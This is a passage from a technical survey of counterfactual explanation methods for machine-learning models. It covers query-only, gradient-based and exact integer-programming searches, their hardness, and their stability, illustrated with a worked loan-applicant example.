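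Virgolin and Fracaros compared CoGS, their own method, with other query-only searches on five datasets. For random forests, CoGS and DiCE's genetic mode found a valid counterfactual for every input. Depending on the dataset, growing spheres found one for 30% to 100% of inputs, LORE for 20% to 68%, and the Nelder–Mead method for 3% to 14%. LORE was slow, so it ran on fewer inputs with a smaller budget. Growing spheres did best on the housing dataset, which has only one categorical feature. This fits its design, since it had to treat categories such as marital status as numbers, and a distance of 2 between "single" and "widowed" is meaningless.

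Other genetic searches also use the model's probabilities. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, give the example of two altered loan applications with approval probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7. Their program compares two candidates on distance, validity and other goals in order of importance, moving to the next goal only if the difference is too small to matter. This avoids adding the goals into one number with arbitrary weights. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the program produced clearly better validity than MOC, an earlier genetic method that treats all goals as equally important, and roughly equal results on the three other goals.

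### Estimating a gradient

With scores, a program can also estimate the gradient and follow it, as in Wachter's method. Let s be the model's score and h a small step in one feature. A Taylor expansion gives

s(x + h) = s(x) + h·s′ + h²·s″/2 + h³·s‴/6 + …

s(x − h) = s(x) − h·s′ + h²·s″/2 − h³·s‴/6 + …

The central difference, (s(x + h) − s(x − h)) / 2h, estimates the slope s′ of the model's score s with an error of about h²·s‴/6. Here x is the value of one feature and h is a small step. The estimate takes two queries per feature, so a model with m features needs 2m queries for each gradient.

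With h = 1, the loan applicant's score is −0.9 at an income of 31 and −1.1 at an income of 29, so the slope for income is 0.2/2 = 0.10. The score is −1.2 at a debt of 11 and −0.8 at a debt of 9, so the slope for debt is −0.4/2 = −0.20. Both slopes are exact because the toy model is linear. With a curved model, the explainer would need to estimate the slopes again after each move.

Categorical features often increase the number of queries a search needs. A neural network needs numeric inputs, so programmers usually give each category its own column, which holds 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. This turns the 12 features of the Adult dataset into 103 columns, so one central-difference gradient takes 206 queries and a search with 1,000 steps takes 206,000. One-sided differences, which compare each trial with the original score, would need 104 queries per step but are less accurate.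 Many of these queries also describe impossible people, such as an applicant who is 0.99 married, and a bank's service that accepts only "married" or "single" could not process them.

For ensembles of decision trees, the slope estimated this way is usually zero, because a small step rarely crosses a threshold. Suppose that, with debt held fixed, the share of a forest's trees voting for approval is 0.25 for incomes below 28, 0.30 between 28 and 33, and 0.45 above 33. For an applicant with an income of 30, a step of 1 tests 29 and 31. Both return 0.30, so the estimated slope is zero. A step of 4 tests 26 and 34 and gives a slope of (0.45 − 0.25)/8 = 0.025.

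Near a threshold, the estimate depends heavily on the step size. At an income of 32.995, a step of 0.01 gives (0.45 − 0.30)/0.02 = 7.5, but a step of 0.001 gives zero. With h = 0.01, a forest with 50 income thresholds between 0 and 100 would give a non-zero estimate at no more than 1% of incomes. That share falls towards zero as h shrinks, which is what "zero almost everywhere" means. A large step shows how the score changes over a wide interval, but it no longer gives the slope at x. Brughmans and colleagues call numerical gradients a computational bottleneck for tree ensembles, which are among the best models for tabular data.

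### When the model returns only a decision

Without scores, a program cannot tell how close a failed candidate came to succeeding. This does not affect growing spheres or CoGS. Surrogate trees and brute force also work without scores, but bisection could have been faster with them. In the brute-force example, the applicant scores −1 and the approved candidate scores 0.3. If the score rises evenly between them, it reaches zero 1/1.3, or 77%, of the way along. This one calculation replaces ten halvings, and on a curved model it would at least give a better point to test than the middle.

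NICE still finds a counterfactual because it can always fall back on the real record. But the bank refuses every combination until one succeeds, so NICE has no basis for choosing which value to copy first, and its explanation may include unnecessary changes.

Searches that move in small steps from x are affected most. With a formula like CoGS's, x has a value of 1, because its decision is wrong but its distance from itself is zero. Any nearby input that the bank also refuses has a slightly higher value. A program looking for the lowest value by comparing only nearby points would therefore stay at x. This probably explains the poor success rate of Nelder–Mead, which Virgolin and Fracaros ran with the same formula. When it did succeed, its counterfactuals were about as good as those of CoGS.

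### Fewer queries per explanation

Thousands of queries are a problem when the owner of the model charges for each one. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, address this with a statistical model of the answers received so far. ACE assumes that a smooth hidden function f lies behind the decisions, with approval wherever f is at least 0.5. It starts with about 30 queries and fits a Gaussian process, a method that estimates f at every untested input and also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. It then looks for an input with a low value of

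distance from x + λ · |f − 0.5|

plus penalties for changing many features and for looking unlike real data. The weight λ has the same purpose as in Wachter's objective.

At each step, ACE queries the candidate with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best input so far, counting cases where it would be worse as zero. It can be high because the candidate's estimate is good or because the estimate is very uncertain. After each query, ACE updates the estimates, raises λ and repeats. It needs only the model's decisions because the Gaussian process estimates the scores.

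Guerrero and Rojas explained random forests on eight datasets. The table gives the results on the four with only numerical features, averaged over 100 inputs per dataset, with distances in standard deviations. BayCon is an earlier search that also uses a surrogate.

| Dataset (features) | ACE: queries | ACE: distance | BayCon: queries | BayCon: distance | Growing spheres: queries | Growing spheres: distance |
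|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood (4) | 63 | 1.83 | 1,091 | 0.82 | 30,633 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes (8) | 72 | 2.46 | 1,239 | 2.04 | 27,463 | 3.20 |
| Breast cancer (9) | 67 | 2.45 | 2,045 | 2.42 | 36,803 | 2.62 |
| KC2, software defects (21) | 57 | 4.05 | 3,730 | 2.57 | 79,763 | 9.59 |

ACE used far fewer queries than BayCon on all four datasets, but BayCon found closer counterfactuals on each. In another test, which measured distance in the features' original units, the gap in distance was sometimes very large. For one diabetes patient, growing spheres used 28,013 queries and got within 5.5 of the original input, while ACE used 71 and ended 34 away. The paper calls growing spheres "slightly better" on distance there, which understates the difference. However, ACE's counterfactuals looked more like real data, which its penalty rewards, and all its runs in that test were valid.

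### Proposals from a language model

A language model can suggest plausible changes without training on the bank's data, but those changes may not get the applicant approved. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, Tabei (2026) therefore has the decision model check the proposals. The method, ReCo-MCTS, builds a tree with the refused applicant at its root and an altered version of the applicant at every other node. At each step, it selects a node and asks the language model for five sets of changes, each altering at most three features. It discards sets that break fixed rules, such as by lowering the applicant's age, and queries the decision model about the rest. The language model's prompt includes recent proposals and their outcomes.

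To decide where to continue, the program gives each node the score

W/N + √2 · √(ln P / N)

where N is the number of visits to the node, W its total reward and P the number of visits to its parent. The reward is higher for approved, close and novel candidates. If a parent has 20 visits, a node with a total reward of 3 from five visits scores 1.69. A node with a reward of 0.5 from its only visit scores 2.95, so the program explores that one first, even though its average reward is lower.

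Tabei allowed 30 calls to the language model per applicant and tested 400 inputs from four datasets. ReCo-MCTS found an average of 75.20 distinct counterfactuals using 126.6 queries to the decision model. DiCE's random mode found 21.04 using 10,000 queries, and none with limits of 150 or 1,000. But ReCo-MCTS took 232.2 seconds per applicant, compared with 1.03 for DiCE, and usually changed about twice as many features. The comparison favours a method built to produce as many counterfactuals as possible. ReCo-MCTS makes sense when queries to the decision model are scarce and language-model calls are affordable, but an applicant who only wants one simple change would do better with DiCE.

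### Generators trained in advance

All of these methods start a new search for every applicant. Samoilescu and colleagues instead trained a neural network, the generator, to produce counterfactuals directly. During training, the generator alters an input, the program queries the black-box model with the result, and the reward is 1 if the model gives the target decision and 0 otherwise. This reward has no gradient, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from past queries. The critic's gradients are then used to train the generator, with penalties for large changes and unrealistic results. As with EMAP, none of these gradients come from the black-box model, so the method is model-agnostic.

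Training the generator took 100,000 steps with a batch of 128 proposals each, or about 12.8 million queries. After that, an explanation takes one pass through the generator, one query for the original decision and ideally one more to check the result. Training therefore uses as many queries as about 128 explanations from a genetic search at 100,000 queries each, or about 200,000 explanations from ACE at 65 queries each. The final check is worthwhile because the generator's average validity ranged from 87% to 99% across the five datasets, compared with 93% to 100% for DiCE's random mode.

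A generator is also specific to the model queried during its training. If the bank raises its threshold from z = 0 to z = 0.5, the old generator will keep proposing points such as (32, 6), which the bank now refuses. Tabei notes that learned generators typically need retraining after such a change, which means running the training queries again. Growing spheres or ACE would query the new model the next time someone ran them.

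### Language models behind an API

Many people use language models only through an API, a service that receives a prompt and returns text, so query-only methods are often the only option. A chatbot's reply usually isn't a decision that can flip, so *CELL your Model* (2024) instead scores how far the reply to an altered prompt departs from the original prompt or reply. It splits the prompt into pieces, masks some of them, and has a smaller language model fill the gaps. One version makes the best single replacement at each step. The other adapts its search to a fixed budget of calls, because calls on long documents are expensive.

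*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) also explains outputs through changes to the prompt. It argues that methods based on a model's internals require deep expertise, are hard to transfer between architectures and may not produce explanations that people can interpret. But the same prompt can produce different replies, so a changed reply may be due to chance. A program that repeats each prompt ten times to check needs ten times as many queries.

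The approach that needs the fewest queries is to ask the language model to explain itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the same model labels a text, edits it as little as possible to change the label, and then labels the edited text as a validity check. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) applied a similar test to seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Without further instructions, the models' edits usually changed the label but were much larger than necessary. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, the successful edits were closer to minimal, but many more edits failed to change the label.

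## How explainers use gradients or the model's structure

An explainer can use gradients to calculate which way to change any input, instead of finding out by trial. If it has the model's full structure, it can rule out whole regions of inputs at once.

### Gradient search

The one-step calculation of (32, 6) works for any linear model. Let w be the model's weights, here 0.10 for income and −0.20 for debt. The score z rises fastest in the direction of w, and a move of t·w raises it by t·|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The refused applicant needs 1 more point, so t = 1/0.05 = 20. In general,

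c = x − (z(x) / |w|²) · w

which here gives (30, 10) + 20 · (0.10, −0.20) = (32, 6).

The slopes of a neural network change from point to point, so no such formula exists for it. The program instead minimises the loss that Wachter and colleagues proposed, λ · (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c), in small steps. If d is squared straight-line distance, the gradient of this loss is

2λ · (f(c) − y′) · ∇f(c) + 2 · (c − x)

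where ∇f(c) is the model's own gradient at the candidate c. The program multiplies the result by a step size α and subtracts it from c. The first term moves the candidate towards the target score, and the second moves it back towards x.

With λ = 20, α = 0.1 and a target score of 0, the search starts at the applicant's own figures, where the score is −1 and the distance is zero. The gradient there is (−4, 8), so the first step leads to (30.4, 9.2), with a score of −0.8. The distance term now has a small effect, the gradient shrinks to (−2.4, 4.8), and the next candidate is (30.64, 8.72). Each step covers 40% of the remaining way to (31, 8). After ten steps the candidate is less than £20 from that point.

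At (31, 8) the two terms cancel and the search stops short of approval. The score there is −1/(1 + λ/20), so raising λ brings it closer to 0 but never to 0. The program can instead aim slightly past the threshold. With a target of 0.1, the stopping point reaches the approval line at λ = 200 and moves beyond it, towards (32.2, 5.6), as λ rises further. Wachter and colleagues accepted a similar small miss. They trained a network to predict diabetes from eight measurements, then searched for changes that would give each patient a risk score of 0.5. The changes they found gave scores of 0.51.

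A large λ also makes the loss steeper, so a step size that worked before can become too large. With λ = 180 and α = 0.1, the search alternates forever between (30, 10) and (33.6, 2.8). Wachter and colleagues used Adam, which usually prevents this by adapting its step size to the recent gradients. They found that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well.

The choice of distance determines how many features change. With squared distance, the first pound of any change adds almost nothing to the distance, so the search alters every feature that helps. If the distance instead sums the absolute changes, each divided by its feature's median absolute deviation, an extra £1,000 of income adds 0.1 to the distance and 0.1 to the score, while £1,000 less debt adds 0.25 to the distance and 0.2 to the score. Income raises the score more per unit of distance, and at λ = 20 the loss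 is lowest at an income of 39.75 with the debt unchanged.

For a neural network, the loss may have several low points, and the gradient at one of them doesn't show whether a lower one exists elsewhere. Random restarts make the search more likely to find the lowest one, but they can't guarantee it.

### Categorical features

Gradient search changes features in small steps, so it can give a categorical feature a value that matches no category. In the law school data that Wachter and colleagues used, race was either 0 (white) or 1 (black), but the search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Limiting the values to the range from 0 to 1 would have removed the negative ones but left the fractions. They instead ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result. This takes little compute for one feature with two values, but three features with four, five and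 six categories would need 120 searches.

In DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues avoided the extra searches by letting each category's column vary between 0 and 1. DiCE adds a large penalty when the columns for one feature don't add up to 1, and at the end it picks the category with the largest value.

Rounding at the end of the search can undo the result. Suppose the loan model adds 0.8 to the score of home owners, and for a tenant the search ends at an income of 34, a debt of 8.6 and a housing entry that is 0.4 "owner" and 0.6 "tenant". The score is exactly 0, which is enough for approval, but no applicant can have that housing entry. Rounding it to "tenant" lowers the score to −0.32, and the bank refuses. The program therefore has to query the model again after rounding.

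### Several counterfactuals at once

DiCE searches for k counterfactuals together and minimises one loss for the whole set:

(1/k) · Σ hinge(cᵢ) + (0.5/k) · Σ d(cᵢ, x) − det(K)

The last term rewards diversity. K is a matrix with one row and one column for each counterfactual. The entry for cᵢ and cⱼ is 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)), which is 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two counterfactuals, the determinant det(K) is 1 minus the square of their shared entry.

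One set of advice for the loan applicant contains an income of 40 and an income of 41, both with the old debt. The distance between them, averaged over the two features, is 0.05, so the shared entry is 0.952 and the determinant is 0.09. Another set contains an income of 40 with the old debt, and a debt of 5 with the old income. Their distance is 1.125, so the entry is 0.47 and the determinant is 0.78. The second set is slightly farther from the applicant on average, but this adds only 0.02 to the loss, so DiCE's total loss is still lower for the second set. The determinant never exceeds 1, so the benefit of moving counterfactuals farther apart soon levels off.

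The hinge term is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's raw score before it becomes a probability. The bank approves at s = 0, but the penalty disappears only at s = 1, a probability of about 0.73. An income of £40,000 would be enough for approval, but the loss for a single counterfactual is lowest at £50,000, because the extra £10,000 adds 0.25 to the distance term and removes a penalty of 1. DiCE can then reset small changes in numerical features, one at a time, as long as the decision holds. A change of £20,000 is too large for that correction.

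Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with simpler methods, including independent searches from random starting points, on four datasets. When they asked for up to ten counterfactuals, nearly all of DiCE's were valid and distinct. On COMPAS, a bail-decision dataset with only one numerical feature, none of the simpler methods found more than six of these for any defendant. DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the original input than the simpler methods' were, as its loss would suggest.

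### Linear models and integer programs

A gradient search can fail to find a counterfactual even when one exists. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) determined whether one exists for linear models by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here those unknowns are 0 or 1 and represent choices.

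The program starts from a list of permitted changes to each feature, each with a penalty. The solver chooses exactly one entry per feature, where "no change" is always an option and the only one for features such as age. It looks for the combination with the lowest penalty that raises the score by at least the amount the applicant lacks.

Suppose the loan applicant can raise income by 0 or 5 and cut debt by 0, 2 or 4. Raising income by 5 adds 0.5 to the score, and cutting debt by 2 or 4 adds 0.4 or 0.8. The applicant needs 1 more point, so only the income rise combined with the larger debt cut works, which leads to (35, 6). If a debt cut of 4 is impossible, the best combination adds only 0.9, which proves that no permitted change will get the loan.

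When there are dozens of features and rules such as "change at most one of these three", the solver uses branch and bound. It fixes a few choices and calculates the best result the remaining choices could give. If even that result requires too large a change or doesn't reach the target prediction, the solver discards the whole branch. Once it has discarded or solved every branch, the solution it has found with the smallest change is optimal. If it hasn't found any solution by then, none exists.

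Ustun and colleagues used this to audit credit models. They trained logistic regressions to predict credit card defaults from 16 features of 30,000 people, varying the strength of a penalty that pushes the models to use fewer features. With weak penalties, every refused person had some permitted change that would reverse the decision, but with strong penalties some people had none, although the models' test errors were almost the same. The cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can change. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records recent defaults.

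In another audit, they trained a model on data without anyone under 35. The median young adult the model refused would have had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles, such as from the 20th to the 86th. With a model trained on everyone, the figure was 14 percentiles.

These proofs cover only the changes the auditor listed as permitted. If the list is too short, a person with a realistic option appears to have none. If it includes an income of $1 million, everyone appears able to change the model's decision. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits, because the audit's cost function gives absurd advice a very high value.

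### A forest of three stumps

A decision stump is a decision tree with a single question. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with three stumps and approves a loan when at least two of them vote for it. They vote for approval if

- income is at least 35
- income is at least 38
- debt is at most 9

The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 gets no votes. A small change to either amount does not change any votes, so the gradient is zero.

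FOCUS, the smoothing method by Lučić and colleagues, restores a slope. With the standard S-shaped curve σ, the smoothed share of votes is

⅓ · [σ(income − 35) + σ(income − 38) + σ(9 − debt)]

which is 0.09 for the applicant. The slope for debt is 28 times the slope for income, because the applicant is only 1 away from the debt threshold. A search therefore cuts the debt first and barely moves the income.

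A curve five times steeper imitates the real stumps better, but its slope at an income of 30 is practically zero again. The gentler curve gives wrong answers near the thresholds. At an income of 35 and a debt of 9, two real stumps vote for approval, but the smoothed share is only 0.35. The smoothed forest approves at an income of 36 and a debt of 8, where the share is 0.53. A program can partly correct this error by testing each point on the real trees and stopping as soon as they approve.

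Lučić reports that FOCUS found counterfactuals for every input in the tests, and that these were closer to the original inputs than those found by earlier methods for trees. But searching a smoothed forest can't prove that a counterfactual is the nearest one.

### Exact search in tree ensembles

The stumps divide all possible applicants into six cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same votes:

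| | Debt above 9 | Debt at most 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 35 | 0 votes | 1 vote |
| Income from 35 to below 38 | 1 vote | 2 votes |
| Income of 38 or more | 2 votes | 3 votes |

Only the closest point of each approved cell can be the nearest counterfactual. The distance is the sum of the changes, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation. An income of 35 and a debt of 9 is the nearest, at 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An income of 38 with the debt unchanged has a distance of 0.8, and the point that meets all three conditions has a distance of 1.05.

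A real forest has far too many cells to list. Ten features with 50 thresholds each give more than 10¹⁷. An integer program describes them without listing them. Let a, b and c be 1 if the stumps for 35, 38 and debt vote for approval, and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises

0.5a + 0.3b + 0.25c

subject to a + b + c ≥ 2 and b ≤ a. The 0.3 is the cost of going from 35 to 38. The second condition keeps the votes consistent. Without it, the solver would choose b and c for a total of 0.55, which describes someone who earns at least 38 and less than 35.

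Branch and bound proves that no solution has a cost below 0.75 by checking both values of c. If c is 0, both income stumps must vote for approval, at a cost of 0.8. If c is 1, at least one income stump must do so, and b requires a, so the cost is at least 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, wrote an integer program called OCEAN that finds counterfactuals for whole forests. A solver's work tends to grow with the number of yes-or-no choices. Earlier programs had one choice for every leaf of every tree, but OCEAN has one for each level of a tree, recording whether the path goes left or right. A tree with five levels and 32 leaves therefore needs five choices instead of 32. Further constraints ensure that a single set of feature values fits the paths through all the trees.

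"Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles" compares OCEAN with feature tweaking, a fast heuristic that goes through the alternative paths in each tree, on forests of 100 trees. On six datasets, the heuristic's counterfactuals were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far from the original inputs as the nearest ones. On two others, it found none. If a counterfactual were ten times as far away as the nearest one, an applicant who needed to earn only £2,000 more could be told to earn £20,000 more.

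Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, warn that a heuristic may give some people nearly the smallest change needed and others a much larger one. People could not tell from the explanation which they had received.

However, the nearest counterfactual is often unrealistic. Parmentier and Vidal tested plausibility with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separates unusual inputs from the rest in a few splits. On credit card default data, none of the 20 nearest counterfactuals passed. When OCEAN included the isolation forest as constraints, all 20 passed, but their average distance from the original inputs rose from 0.03 to 0.56. On two other datasets, all the nearest counterfactuals were already plausible, and the distance did not change.

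Khouna and colleagues gave the same problem to a constraint programming solver, which works with ranges of values instead of only 0s and 1s. Each numerical feature has one unknown, which is the number of the interval it falls in, such as 0, 1 or 2 for the three income intervals in the stump example. Switching to a different distance takes little extra work, because only the distance value that the program looks up for each interval changes.

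Their solver and OCEAN's are also useful before they finish, because both give the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the cost of any other. If the best one has a cost of 0.80 and the bound is 0.70, the applicant knows that no alternative has a cost more than 12.5% lower.

### Models as logical formulas

MACE, the method that turns a model into a logical formula, would describe approval by the three stumps as

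(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)

where a means "income is at least 35", b "income is at least 38" and c "debt is at most 9". With a distance limit δ of 0.7 the solver finds no solution, and with 0.8 it returns one. Ten such questions narrow a range of 1 down to about 0.001.

MACE therefore finds the nearest counterfactual only to within a chosen tolerance. Parmentier and Vidal set this tolerance to 0.001, and on two of the four datasets where MACE finished in time, its counterfactuals were 1.1 and 1.2 times as far away as the nearest ones. This is probably because the smallest distances were only a few thousandths, so the tolerance was large by comparison.

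The formula approach covers models that the tree programs can't describe, such as neural networks. For forests, the programs built around trees are usually better. Khouna and colleagues compared MACE, OCEAN, their own program and one based on maximum satisfiability, which requires some conditions to hold and penalizes breaking others. The maximum satisfiability program did best when each tree cast one whole vote, because a majority of votes is easy to express in logic. Their own program did best when trees contributed fractional scores. MACE came first in one of 3,380 comparisons.

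All these proofs are about a mathematical description of the model, which has to match the software exactly. For example, a counterfactual with an income of exactly 35 is valid if the code tests for "at least 35" but invalid if it tests for "more than 35". Khouna and colleagues had to adjust OCEAN's solver settings to make its results agree with the software that ran the forests. Querying the model once on the finished counterfactual catches this kind of error, but no single query can check a proof that no counterfactual exists.

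### How hard exact counterfactuals are

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results on how the computation needed to find these explanations grows with the size of the model. Most of the results concern yes-or-no features and whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance.

| Model | Difficulty |
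|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Neural network with ReLU units (the max(0, t) units of the earlier example) | NP-complete |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of decision trees | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of linear models | NP-complete |

A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows such a method for any NP-complete or NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove P = NP, which most experts think is false.

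The nearest counterfactual is easy to find for a single tree because each leaf covers a box of inputs. The program finds the nearest point in every box with the desired decision, one feature at a time, and keeps the closest. Ensembles are harder because the boxes of different trees overlap in a vast number of combinations. For a linear model with yes-or-no features, the task is easy if the distance is the number of changes, since the program can make the most helpful changes first until the decision flips. This method fails if the distance weights changes differently, as in the audits by Ustun and colleagues. The task is then a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so they needed an integer program. The problem is also NP-complete for a linear model if the counterfactual must be realistic and a neural network is used to determine which inputs are.

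Artelt and colleagues then proved that approximately minimising Wachter's loss can be just as hard when features are binary. Their result covers neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a loss within a factor of 2^p(n) of the lowest, where n is the model's size and p is any polynomial. An earlier result for neural networks had ruled out only factors of up to about ln n.

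The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a model. The goal of the puzzle is to find values that satisfy many conditions at once, such as "A is false, or B is true, or C is false". Each condition becomes a small tree that outputs 0 if the condition holds and an enormous number if it doesn't, and the target is for the outputs to total 0. Any input that breaks a condition has an enormous loss, so even a very rough approximation would have to find a solution to the puzzle, if there is one.

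The theorem is less of an obstacle for a bank that has already approved a customer. Its proof relies on the difficulty of finding any input with the desired output, and that customer's record is such an input. If the model uses 20 yes-or-no features and distance is the number of features changed, the record differs from the applicant's in at most 20 features. The nearest counterfactual differs in at least one, so the record is at most 20 times as far away. Finding the nearest counterfactual can still be hard.

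These results also describe the worst case, which real forests rarely reach. In experiments by Khouna and colleagues on forests of 100 trees with up to five levels, OCEAN and the constraint program each proved its solutions optimal for more than 99% of inputs within a 15-minute limit. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers for mixed-integer programs have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

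Parmentier and Vidal want optimal counterfactuals to become a requirement for transparency, while Artelt and colleagues suggest giving up the search for the best counterfactual and settling for one with reasonable properties. Requiring optimal counterfactuals is realistic for forests of the size that Khouna and colleagues tested, and a bank with access to the trees has little excuse for advice that is ten times more demanding than necessary. No comparable record of exact solutions exists for large neural networks.

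Much less is known about numerical features such as income and debt. Forests are an exception, because their thresholds reduce every numerical feature to a list of intervals. Artelt and colleagues note that it remains unclear how close the results of many gradient-based methods are to optimal.

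## Whether the same or a similar input gets the same explanation

An explainer has repeat-run stability if it returns the same counterfactuals every time for the same input and model. It has nearby-input stability if similar people with the same decision receive similar counterfactuals. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, reports the main argument for nearby-input stability, which is that advice is hard to justify if it differs radically between similar people.

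An explainer can have either property without the other. Suppose the bank drops its formula and approves anyone who earns at least £35,000 or owes at most £8,000. A refused applicant can then get the loan by changing either income or debt alone. The table gives the mixed distance of each change, using the same median absolute deviations as before (10 for income and 4 for debt).

| Applicant (thousands) | Distance if income rises to 35 | Distance if debt falls to 8 |
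|---|---|---|
| Income 30.4, debt 10 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Income 30, debt 9.8 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

A program that calculates both distances and returns the smaller change uses no random numbers, so it gives each applicant the same answer every time. But its answer is to earn £4,600 more for one applicant and to repay £1,800 for the other, although their incomes differ by only £400 and their debts by £200.

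On the bank's original formula, by contrast, growing spheres gives similar applicants similar advice but almost never gives the same applicant exactly the same advice twice, because its random points differ between runs. For the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, about half the runs with the settings used earlier end within 1.8 (£1,800) of the nearest counterfactual, (32, 6). For someone with an income of 31 and the same debt, the answers scatter around (32.8, 6.4).

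### What makes explanations vary

Random sampling causes the scatter in growing spheres. A larger sample reduces it, but does not help when two routes are equally short. Under the either-or rule, an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 is 0.25 away from approval by either route. If growing spheres first divides each feature by its median absolute deviation, the two boundaries are equally far away, and about half the runs will advise a higher income and half a lower debt. Drawing a million points would bring the answer closer to one of the boundaries, but which one would still be random.

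Random starting points have a similar effect on searches that follow a slope, because the loss can have several low points and the search ends in whichever one it starts near. Trying several starts and keeping the best result, as Wachter and colleagues did, makes the outcome steadier. If 30% of starting points lead to the lowest point, a program that tries ten finds it in 97% of runs, compared with 30% for a program that tries one.

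Some variation comes from parts of the program that don't seem random. A solver may return any of several solutions that meet its conditions. A program that retrains a surrogate or an autoencoder on each run gets a slightly different model each time. Parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of a score.

Programmers can usually make a random search repeatable by fixing its seed, the number from which a computer generates its sequence of random numbers. Every run then gives the same advice, but the choice of advice is still arbitrary, because another seed might have given the applicant different advice. A bank could even try several seeds and keep the explanation it liked best. Anyone measuring how much an explainer's results vary should therefore change the seed between runs.

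None of these causes depends on whether the program reads the model's internals. A query-only program can avoid random numbers, and a gradient program can start at a random point.

### The Antwerp benchmark

In *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, Mazzine and Martens (2021) measured the repeat-run stability of ten algorithms on 22 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer and picked up to 100 random inputs from each class, which gave 3,925 inputs across all datasets. They ran each algorithm twice on every input with its default settings and scored the result 1 if the two counterfactuals were identical and 0 if not.

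The table shows the share of results each program reproduced. The programs are the versions that existed in 2021, and some have changed since.

| Algorithm | What it uses from the model | Numerical data | Categorical data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI, real gradients | Gradients | 92% | 52% | 24% |
| ALIBI, estimated gradients | Queries | 18% | 68% | 30% |
| CADEX | Gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
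| DiCE | Gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ML-Explain | Gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SynAS | Gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MACE | Full structure | All but one input | 100% | 100% |
| LORE | Queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SEDC | Queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Growing spheres | Queries | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The two ALIBI rows come closest to a controlled test of model access, because they show results for the same algorithm with and without the network's weights. Real gradients were far better on numerical data, but estimated gradients did slightly better on categorical and mixed data, where neither version was reliable.

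Mazzine and Martens don't explain the gap on numerical data. One possible cause is rounding. A central difference divides the difference between two model scores by 2h, so it magnifies small errors. If each model score has a rounding error of 0.00000003, which is typical of the 32-bit numbers in neural networks, and h is 0.0001, the estimated slope can be wrong by 0.0003. If the errors change between runs, the search ends in a slightly different place. The stability score would then be 0 even if the two answers differed by a penny, so many of the 82% of results that did not match may differ too little for an applicant to notice.

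The other rows show no advantage for either kind of explainer. CADEX follows gradients and SEDC only queries the model, and both reproduced everything. SEDC is stable because it replaces feature values with their averages in the data, which involves no randomness. The average income of the bank's five known applicants is 35, so under the either-or rule SEDC would suggest an income of £35,000 to every refused applicant. Under the original formula it would find no counterfactual for the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, because the bank also refuses an income of 35 with that debt, and raising the debt to the average of 12.4 would hurt the application.

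Some of the perfect scores probably come from fixed random numbers. LORE creates its artificial inputs with a genetic algorithm, and DiCE can start its search at random points, yet both reproduced every result. Mazzine and Martens note that growing spheres, MACE and the two ALIBI versions offered no option to set a seed, which suggests that the other programs did. Even without that option, only 32 of growing spheres' 1,000 results on mixed data differed. Independent random points should almost never match, so its software probably reused the same random numbers in most runs.

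The printed formula for the score is also flawed, because it adds up the differences between the two counterfactuals' features and treats a total of zero as a match. If one run returns "owner" and the other "tenant", one column differs by 1 and another by −1, so the total is zero. The benchmark's code may compare the results correctly, but if it follows the formula, the scores on categorical and mixed data are too high.

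The score also doesn't measure whether a counterfactual is valid, so a program that returned the same invalid answer every time would score 100%. ML-Explain had perfect stability but the worst average rank for coverage of all ten programs.

On the other measures, no algorithm was best on all of them. CADEX found a valid counterfactual for 90% of inputs, more than any other algorithm. Growing spheres found the closest counterfactuals, with an average straight-line distance of 0.75 on data rescaled to make the features comparable, compared with 4.3 for CADEX. SEDC and SynAS changed the fewest features, between 7% and 13% on average.

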